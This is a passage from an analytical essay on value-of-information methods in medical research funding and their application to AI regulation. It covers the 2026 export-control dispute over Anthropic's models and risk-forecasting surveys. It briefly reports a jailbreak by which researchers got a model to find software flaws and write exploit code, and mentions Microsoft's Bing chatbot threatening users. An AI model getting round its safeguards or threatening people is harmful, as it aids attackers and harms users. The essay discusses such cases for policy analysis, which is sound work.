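Eight of the nine scores changed, but the committee did not switch any recommendation between approval and rejection. The trial with by far the highest estimated value started with the worst score, and the estimate did not improve that score.

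The committee may have responded more to negative value estimates than to positive ones. Scores worsened by an average of 0.55 points for the five trials with negative values and by only 0.05 for the four with positive values. With so few proposals, this difference could easily be due to chance, and Carlson and colleagues found no significant link between the estimates and the changes in score. The study also had no comparison group, so some scores might have changed anyway when the committee reviewed the proposals a second time.

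A standard EVSI can't be negative, because a payer can always ignore the results. These values could be negative because Bennette and colleagues assumed, at SWOG's request, that doctors would choose treatments for their health benefits alone. A successful trial could then lead doctors to adopt a drug that cost more than its benefits were worth, even at $150,000 per QALY.

Some investigators complained that this punished them for drug prices they did not control. Carlson and colleagues therefore added a second estimate that left out treatment costs. Others objected that trials in rare cancers could never compete, so the team also showed the value per patient. Of the 12 committee members who answered a survey at the end, five supported including the estimates in the review process, two opposed it and five were neutral.

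### Has the method become routine?

AHRQ found 52 published value-of-information analyses from 1990 to 2010, 19 of them conducted by the British Health Technology Assessment programme. AHRQ also asked research organisations how they set priorities. Of the 31 that provided information, only NICE, working through the same programme, explicitly used the method when recommending research.

*Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* is more optimistic. It reports that the method has gained popularity with AHRQ, PCORI and other large funders, although expert judgment is probably still the most common approach. But much of what AHRQ and PCORI funded was research on the method, along with pilots such as SWOG's. None of the pilots required a committee to act on the results, and the Trial Forge guidance is advice to researchers rather than a condition of funding.

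Analysts now sometimes estimate the value of a further trial when they report an earlier one. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* (2025) does this for tests that check whether patients with a recorded penicillin allergy are really allergic. A trial of 1,267 people would cost £2.37 million and take 46 months. It would have a net value of £17.2 million if it measured only clinical outcomes, but £241.5 million if it also recorded costs and quality of life.

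A funder would learn from this that quality-of-life questionnaires should be required. But the totals are probably too high, because they don't seem to account for the 46 months the trial would take.

### Why so few funders use it

Lack of time and skills was a good explanation in 2004. Analysing all 45 topics for which the Health Technology Assessment programme wrote vignettes each year would have taken about six full-time researchers, and Claxton and colleagues doubted that Britain had enough trained people. The explanation is weaker now that SWOG's estimates take less than a week and software does the calculations in minutes. A funder would still need someone who could build a small model, but their work would cost very little compared with a trial.

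Distrust of the models is more reasonable. British panel members asked how the analyses dealt with poorly conducted trials. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan raised a related problem, which the NICE pilot discusses. Models often use a stand-in for what the payer wants to know, such as results in trial patients instead of ordinary ones. Ignoring that gap makes the EVPI too low, but it also makes the EVSI too high for a new trial that measures the same stand-in.

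Advocates reply that committees can't avoid such judgments. In the report on the NICE pilot, Claxton and colleagues argue that committee members who vote on a study are already doing a value-of-information analysis in their heads, without stating their assumptions. Voting also favours the most popular view, so it may overlook a study with a small chance of a very large benefit.

This is a good argument for showing committees an estimate, but it does not prove that the estimate is better than their judgment. A committee may know, for example, that patients will be hard to recruit for a trial, whereas the SWOG estimates were based on the recruitment rates in the proposals.

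Some committee members may not want a formula involved in their decisions. A few at SWOG took no part in the training or the evaluation. Carlson and colleagues conclude that the barriers are mainly cultural, not technical. That seems too simple, because the complaints about drug prices and rare cancers were about what a research funder should value, and the team changed its estimates in response.

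Separate budgets for care and research probably explain more. A study is valuable to a payer because it improves decisions about which treatments to buy, but most research funders do not buy treatments. The Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust controlled far more research money than NICE could influence, and supporting NHS purchasing decisions was not their main purpose. SWOG's investigators wanted to know whether a drug worked, whatever it cost. The one organisation in AHRQ's survey to use the method advised a payer and worked with a cost-effectiveness threshold, which fits this explanation.

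### Did funded trials deliver the predicted value?

The pilots did not include follow-up of the valued studies to check whether the predictions came true. Researchers have measured the influence of funded trials in other ways. Turner, Bhurke and Cook (2015), in *Impact of NIHR HTA Programme funded research on NICE clinical guidelines*, found that 93 of 122 guidelines (76%) cited research funded by the Health Technology Assessment programme, although only three were based on it. In the United States, NIH (2019) reported that 82 of 182 large cancer trials involving SWOG were "practice influential".

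These are respectable records, but neither study compares a trial's benefits with an estimate made before the trial. And a guideline can cite a trial without changing anyone's treatment.

A fair test of an EVSI estimate would need many trials, because the EVSI is an average over all the results a study might have. In the earlier worked example, a trial with 200 patients per arm had a 39% chance of reversing the payer's decision. If one such trial left the decision unchanged, that would not show that the estimate was wrong. If only 10 out of 100 such trials reversed the decision, the analysts would have overstated the uncertainty and therefore the value of the research.

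Researchers could begin with SWOG's nine proposals, whose estimates predate the trials. Ramsey (2025) made the project's data public in *Structured Approach to Prioritizing Cancer Research Using Stakeholders and Value of Information*. Nine proposals are far too few to settle the question, especially if some never became trials, but a large funder that recorded an estimate for every trial it approved could eventually run a proper test.

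## The matching decisions in AI regulation and the dispute over evidence

To use value-of-information analysis outside medicine, an analyst has to say what counts as the treatment and what it would replace. AI regulators make two kinds of decision that fit this pattern, each with a different treatment.

A regulator may have to decide whether to allow an AI system. The system then corresponds to the treatment in a health assessment, and it replaces the older systems and human effort people would otherwise use. The decision may instead be whether to impose a safety rule, such as a duty to report serious incidents. In that case the rule is the treatment, and it replaces whatever companies would do without it.

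### How the burden of proof changes sides

When the evidence on a new treatment is weak, payers tend to keep patients on current care. Following the same practice in the two AI regulation decisions leads to opposite conclusions.

Suppose nobody knows whether a new model would help criminals break into a power company's computers. If the question is whether to allow the model, it stays off the market because the developer has not shown that it is safe. If the question is whether to make developers test for hacking ability before release, there is no rule and the model goes on sale because the regulator has not shown that the danger is real. The same evidence leads to opposite outcomes, so when a politician wants to know more before acting, their position is unclear until they specify the action.

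Choosing the option with the highest expected net benefit avoids this problem, because doing nothing then counts as an option with its own benefits and harms. But the two decisions do differ in who has reason to produce the evidence. A developer has a strong reason to test its own model if it can't sell the model otherwise. No company has a similar reason to find out whether a safety rule works, so a regulator would probably have to collect that evidence itself, perhaps by trying the rule.

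### Claude Mythos Preview: a developer restricts its own model

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic released it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare.

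This resembles a recommendation for use only in research. Nobody can undo a break-in, and the danger falls as companies repair their software, so waiting had some value even if nobody learned anything new about the model. Anthropic also planned to use what it learned to guide how it released later models and designed their safeguards.

However, no outside body demanded specific evidence, and Anthropic named no date or test result that would end the restriction. According to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available but hoped eventually to let people use equally capable models safely.

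Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic still limits the later Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security specialists and life scientists.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Three days after that release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which makes it closer to a rejection than to an approval for use only in research. It applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top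 AI models* (2026).

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). They had learned that Amazon researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

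Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

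Part of the disagreement was about the comparator, as it often is in drug appraisals. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had shown no more danger than models already on sale. But officials may have cared less about those particular flaws than about what the jailbreak implied. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the jailbreak convinced them that others, giving access to much more dangerous abilities, were close. One narrow jailbreak provides some evidence of that, but not much.

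The two sides also differed on whether the order or the model needed supporting evidence, as a new treatment does in health technology assessment. Anthropic applied that test to the order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while the Commerce Department applied it to the model and wanted assurances before anyone went on using it. Anthropic still said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

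Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what standard of evidence it had used, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would lead it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department had not publicly answered any of these questions, which are close to those a NICE committee should answer before it restricts a treatment to research.

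### Back on sale, with conditions

On 26 June the department let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence after deciding that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department could bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

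This is a form of approval with research, although the conditions cover monitoring in general and do not name a question it should answer. The threat of withdrawal is more credible than for a drug because the department had just carried it out. A company can also switch off a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, so early release can mostly be undone unless someone does serious damage with the model before the company notices.

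The threat's legal basis is less clear. Dawn reports that the department had never used this power, and that export-control specialists doubted whether it covers models customers access over the internet.

### What companies can know in advance

Ten days before the order, the president had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

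The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners on 26 June, and by 8 July the company had official clearance for a full launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that it was still unpublished.

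Some secrecy may be justified, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers or teach developers to pass it. But a government could describe the evidence it wants without revealing the test questions. An AI developer that doesn't know the standard has little reason to run the tests early, like a drug company that can't predict what evidence NICE will want.

### The EU allows first and investigates later

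The European Union's AI Act lets companies sell a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, without prior approval. It requires technical documentation for these models, and companies must also assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard computing power as a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only for deciding which models need a closer look.

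The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents and test a model itself. If the testing raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the Union, it can tell the company to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can close a case about such a risk by accepting safety commitments offered by the company and making them binding.

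The table compares these measures with the medical recommendations:

| Measure in 2026 | Closest medical recommendation | Who wanted evidence, and of what | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview limited to partners (April) | Only in research | Anthropic, on safeguards for later models | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Rejection | Commerce Department, on the risk of misuse by foreign military intelligence | A licence, or a decision by the department, with no published test |
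| Fable 5 back on sale (1 July) | Approval with research | Commerce Department, on malicious use and new security risks | No end date for the conditions |
| EU powers over general-purpose models (2 August) | Approval with research | European Commission, on compliance and risks across the EU | Compliance, or binding commitments |

Outright approval has a counterpart too. The June order left Anthropic's other models on sale with no new conditions.

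### The case for waiting until there is evidence of harm

Most people who call for more evidence are talking about rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote and dispute several of them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he said the state's approach must rest on evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argued that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

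Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors were more moderate. They wanted a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily, but supported looking into lighter measures such as incident reporting.

There is a good case for this position. Rules have opportunity costs just as drugs do, because engineers writing compliance reports have less time to repair security flaws, and people lose the benefits of a useful model that is kept off the market. Bad rules may also last a long time, as Medicare's home oxygen programme did. And if speculation about unprecedented disasters is enough to justify a rule, it can justify almost any rule.

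The June order shows what this side worries about. Officials acted on a finding that other models could reproduce, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

The claim that the risks are hypothetical was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now. Mythos Preview's discoveries are direct evidence of dangerous ability, and the Center for American Progress refers to numerous recent incidents in which AI models hacked other systems. None of this is evidence of mass casualties, but a government that waits for that evidence will get it only after the deaths it wanted to prevent.

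### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that demanding too much evidence before passing any rule can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies control much of what outsiders can learn. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents may turn up in court. AI companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI, and some kinds of harm are much harder to measure than others.

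The paper therefore separates substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner.

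They list 15 goals for such rules, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, by their count, the EU had fully met nine of these. The UK, Canada and the United States had each met only one, by setting up a government AI institute.

The 2012 checklist for NICE supports part of this argument, because it can justify approving a poor-value treatment when worthwhile research depends on the approval. A reporting rule produces no data until it is in force, so it could pass the same test even if it had no direct effect on safety.

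The research still has to be worth more than it costs, and Casper and colleagues are less convincing on this. They call the downside of a model register practically negligible, which seems right for a register but not for 15 requirements together. They respond to concerns about the burden by saying that leading developers have already promised to meet the most demanding requirements, but that would not help a smaller company.

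They also do not rank the goals or link each one to a later decision it could change. AI incident reports collected without a specific decision in mind could go largely unused, as the NHS's treatment records did in the Cancer Drugs Fund.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of tobacco companies and their allies, who used scientific doubt to delay regulation. They point out that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's reasoning, but they do not show that it is wrong. Both groups demand more evidence for heavily binding rules than for rules that mainly gather information, so their positions are closer than the rhetoric suggests.

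### When waiting makes action less useful

Another argument for acting early is that a rule may stop working while the regulator waits. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of closing a border in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they have good evidence, closing the border may achieve little. Kolt and colleagues think AI could be similar, because a fault in a widely used model can spread quickly through the many products built on it.

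In terms of the clopidogrel decision, this is like a treatment that patients cannot postpone. That doesn't make every early rule a good one. Epidemiologists know roughly how diseases spread, so they can estimate what closing a border would prevent even when they know little about a particular virus. Regulators have much less basis for estimating what a rule would prevent when they face a new kind of AI failure.

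Kolt and colleagues also want rules that adapt as evidence comes in. They found that leading AI frameworks, including the EU's, provide for changes but do not specify what information should lead to them. They don't consider this omission a serious fault, because nobody can foresee every situation, but Medicare's experience with open-ended data collection suggests that it can be.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Both the 2025 and 2026 editions say that AI is developing faster than evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition described two ways to ease the dilemma. Developers can agree in advance to add protections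 when specified warning signs appear, or governments can require evidence of safety before release.

### Should AI need approval, as drugs do?

Requiring evidence before release would put the burden of proof on the developer. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined this idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as combining a minimum amount of experimentation with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

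The main attraction is that companies pay for the evidence and have a strong reason to finish collecting it. Health care payers found this hard to arrange after approval.

Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying the FDA would be a mistake. A drug is a fixed chemical with a stated use, while developers keep changing a model and other companies build products on top of it. A model's harms may be so unfamiliar that nobody can assign them probabilities. They may also reach people who never used the product, whereas a drug's side effects mostly fall on those who take it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

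By their definition, the United States had only half of approval regulation in mid-2026. The government was deciding when companies could release models, but it had published no minimum standard for the experiments.

Any such standard would also need a limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries set one. In American aviation, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They consider estimates of AI risk far too unreliable for such a limit to decide whether a system is released, so they recommend using it to help choose which abilities, such as hacking, should trigger extra safeguards. They also warn that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates, much as a cost-effectiveness threshold rewards drug companies for optimistic models.

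### Medicine as a precedent

Several of these authors borrow from medicine or public health. Carpenter and Ezell use drug licensing, Kolt and colleagues use pandemic control, and Casper and colleagues use the history of tobacco. None of their proposals draws on health technology assessment or includes a value-of-information analysis.

Drug licensing is an incomplete guide because it settles who must produce the evidence but provides no way to work out how much evidence is worth waiting for, or what people lose during the wait. Casper and colleagues come closest to addressing that question when they argue that governments should first pass rules that produce information, but they do not estimate what that information would be worth.

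## Running the calculation for an AI rule, and where it breaks down

Suppose a regulator is considering a safety rule for one kind of AI model and thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger it addresses is real. (All figures are invented.) Following the rule would cost society 3 units in the first year and a total of 7 in later years. If the danger is real and there is no rule, it would cause 30 units of harm in the first year and 70 in later years. The rule would prevent all of that harm. After a year, everyone finds out whether the danger is real.

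| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule at any time | 20% × (30 + 70) | 20 |
| Permanent rule | 3 + 7 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 20% × (30 + 7) | 7.4 |
| Regulate now, review after a year | 3 + 20% × 7 | 4.4 |

If the regulator could never learn more, it would choose the permanent rule, for an expected loss of 10 units. If it knew the truth today, it would impose the rule only if the danger was real, for an expected loss of 2. The EVPI is therefore 8 units. Evidence that takes a year is worth at most 5.6 units, because it cuts the expected loss from 10 to 4.4 with the rule in force during that year.

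Regulating first is best here only because research can continue under the rule and the regulator can repeal it. If the rule stops the research, or if nobody can repeal it, regulating now loses 10 units and waiting is better. Approving a drug can prevent a trial in the same way.

Waiting and regulating with a review lead to the same decision after the first year, so the choice between them depends only on the first year. In that year, the loss is 3 units with the rule and 30 units multiplied by the chance of danger without it. The two policies are equal when the chance of danger is 10%. At 5%, waiting loses 1.85 units in total and regulating with a review loses 3.35.

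The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the chance of danger above which regulating first is better:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Losses from the danger are 100 times as large | 0.1% |
| Nobody learns the truth unless the rule is in force | 3.2% |
| A rule adopted a year late has a 50% chance of no longer working | 4.9% |
| The rule prevents only half of the harm | 20% |
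| Nobody can repeal the rule | 27% |
| The rule also delays benefits worth 6 units in the first year | 30% |

A regulator needs only a good reason to think the probability is above or below the break-even point, not an exact figure. But that point ranges from 0.1% to 30% depending on assumptions that are all hard to check for AI.

### No agreed unit of harm

NICE can compare different diseases because it measures health in QALYs, and it has a disputed threshold for converting QALYs into money. AI regulators have no equivalent unit or threshold. They may have to weigh deaths from a cyberattack against lost income, or damage to democracy against faster medical research.

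Two surveys published in 2026 used very different scales. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people or cost more than $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about AI events that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Neither survey was intended to price a life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories might not be equivalent. But a regulator that used these scales to convert deaths into dollars would value a life 20,000 times more highly on the second than on the first.

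For the worst disasters, the range is wider still. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, found published values for preventing a global catastrophe that ran from $10 billion to infinity. An infinite loss makes the calculation useless, because it would justify any rule that reduced the chance of catastrophe, however small that chance was.

Other industries have set limits for acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Setting such a limit for AI would require deciding how far benefits can excuse harms and how much the cost of safety measures should count, and more research on AI models would not settle those questions.

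The downsides of a rule are also hard to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that rapid AI progress could prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and add ten years to life expectancy. A rule that held back the most capable models might delay some of those gains, while a duty to report incidents would probably delay very little.

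### Experts who disagree by a factor of more than 100

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week project. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

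If each group used its figure as the chance of danger in the invented example, the worried group would regulate first and the sceptics would wait. But if the harm were 100 times as large, both would regulate first, because the sceptics' 0.12% is just above the break-even chance of 0.1%. They could then argue about whether the rule would work instead of about the probability.

A survey from May and June 2026 shows how much these estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These were the median answers:

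| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median does not show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the panel of 339 experts behind these surveys, attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

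Saeri and colleagues got much higher figures from 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as hacking or designing weapons.

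By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply only about a 15% chance by 2031 of any AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Saeri and colleagues also counted harms such as a global collapse of democracy. They reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and described their figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

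The choice between an average and a median can decide the outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the average was 16.2%. In the invented example, a regulator that used the median would wait, and one that used the average would regulate first. If all the experts are equally credible, the average is the better choice, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But the average also depends on who was willing to answer.

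Past accuracy might show which forecasters to trust, but the record is short. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated that progress more than AI experts. The sceptics in the 2023 project were mainly superforecasters, so their estimate of 0.12% may be too low. However, a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it will kill people.

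Regulators also need to know how much of the danger a rule would remove. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a future with practical safeguards in place. The experts still put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above 10%, so they expected the safeguards to remove at most a little more than half of the risk. A rule that prevented half of the harm would only just break even at a 20% chance of danger.

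### Harms and rules that nobody can undo

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and no regulator can undo deaths that have already happened. If a late rule might fail for these reasons, the break-even chance of danger falls, as the table shows.

Rules can be hard to undo too. Medical payers have seldom withdrawn funding after granting it, and a regulator might be just as slow to repeal a rule that proved unnecessary. At a 20% chance of danger, regulating first is still better than waiting if the regulator would repeal an unnecessary rule at least 46% of the time.

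That comparison assumes that a regulator that waits will always act on bad news. If inertia means it changes course only half the time it should, whether it regulated first or waited, regulating first loses 7.2 units and waiting loses 13.7. Waiting loses more because, in this example, failing to stop a real danger does far more harm than keeping an unneeded rule. For an expensive rule against a minor danger, inertia would be a reason to wait.

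### Evidence that goes out of date

Because AI developers keep replacing their models, a study's findings may not apply for long. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the hours a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, by the end of a one-year study, the newest models might handle tasks about ten times as long as the studied model could.

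In the invented example, a 50% chance that the findings no longer apply when they arrive would halve the value of the evidence, from 5.6 units to 2.8. A rougher four-month study could be worth more, because the task length would only roughly double in that time.

A finding that a model is dangerous should stay useful for longer than a finding that it is safe. If today's model can help a criminal break into a company's computers, next year's model probably can too, unless its developer adds better safeguards. But today's model failing at this is weak evidence that next year's will fail.

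### Developers hold the evidence

NICE can run a drug company's model and see its confidential prices, but outsiders studying AI companies often have to accept less.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access and allowed it to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

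A developer also gains from a favourable verdict, so the regulator has to allow for a biased study. Suppose the study in the invented example never raises a false alarm but misses a real danger half the time. A clean result would lower the chance of danger from 20% to only 11%. The expected loss from lifting the rule would be 7.8 units, compared with 7 units from keeping it. The regulator would keep the rule whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing. A clean result could justify lifting the rule only if the study detected at least 56% of real dangers.

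Even a study conducted honestly may measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite research that found many tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general ability.

A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. If each mission had a 10% chance of disaster, a shuttle would have a 39% chance of completing its first nine safely.

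### Earlier attempts to value this kind of information

Barrett tried to value information about global catastrophes without putting a price on lives. The method divides each option's reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe by its cost and chooses the option with the highest ratio. Research is worth the most a funder could spend on it before the better-informed choice gave no more protection per dollar than the present one:

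Value of research = E[present option's cost × (risk reduction after research / risk reduction before) − new option's cost]

Barrett's example compared two measures. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. Storing a year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, but it could also help people survive a comet impact or a nuclear war. Food storage had an 80% chance of being the better buy if the analysis included nuclear war, but asteroid tracking was almost certainly better if it didn't. Perfect information was worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

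An analysis of AI rules could go wrong in the same way if it covered only one danger. Barrett named AI as a possible catastrophe but did not model it.

The method can rank ways of spending money, but it can't show a regulator whether a rule is worth having at all. Doing nothing prevents no catastrophes, so its ratio is zero and any measure that reduces risk beats it. Judging whether a rule is worthwhile requires someone to decide how much the harm matters. The derivation also treats an average of ratios as a ratio of averages, which is generally wrong, so the dollar figures are only illustrations, as Barrett presents them.

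To find early signs of danger from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The team turned the answers into 75 questions with dates and exact criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view.

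Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for instance by keeping at least 5% of voters out of a national election.

Answering even the best question would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, on average. The question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response, so a regulator that waited for a positive answer would act only after many people had died. The sample was also very small, and the forecasters had to judge unlikely events decades away.

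McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected change in a person's belief, not the expected gain from a better decision. In the invented example, a study that could move the regulator from 20% to either 15% or 30% would change its belief a good deal, but the regulator would still regulate first. A study that could move a regulator from 11% to either 9% or 13% would change its belief less but could change its decision.

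AI may make such forecasts much cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly estimates from several AI models, including how the risks would change if AI progress sped up or slowed down. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions like these as a remaining challenge. A value-of-information calculation needs answers to conditional questions because the regulator has to know what it would believe after each possible result.

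### False precision and endless study

One objection is that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject probability estimates for unprecedented AI disasters, could point out that reasonable assumptions gave break-even chances from 0.1% to 30%. An official who published only one of those figures would mislead people.

A regulator still has to make the judgment if it leaves out the numbers. A regulator that waits in the original example is acting as if the chance of danger were below 10%. Writing that down lets critics say which assumption they reject. If every credible estimate is on the same side of the break-even point, the exact figure doesn't change the decision. If the answer depends on how to value a million deaths, another study of AI models won't settle it, and elected politicians have to decide.

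This reply works for a break-even analysis that shows a range of assumptions, but it is much less convincing as a defence of the EVPI for an AI catastrophe, because that calculation multiplies a disputed probability by a disputed loss.

The other objection is that companies could use the method to justify delay, since there is always something more to study. Casper and colleagues find a version of this problem in the call for evidence by Bommasani and co-authors. The call sets milestones such as a classification of risks and research on how much danger AI adds. Casper and colleagues think these are so vague that existing reports arguably already meet some of them, which makes them useless for deciding when the waiting should end.

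A proper calculation makes delay harder to excuse because it counts the harm expected from waiting. In the original example, that is 6 units for a year without the rule. It also gives no value to a study that couldn't change the decision. But a company that chose the inputs could make waiting look best every time, so the regulator should publish the inputs and have someone independent of the developer check them.

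### What a regulator can still do

A regulator can use much of the method without an agreed unit of harm or a precise probability. It can name the uncertainty that decides the case, choose a study that would reduce it, set a date, and say in advance what it will do after each result. For the earlier question of whether a model would help criminals attack a power company, an invented plan might look like this:

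| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding uncertainty | Does the model help people with little hacking skill break into a power company's network? |
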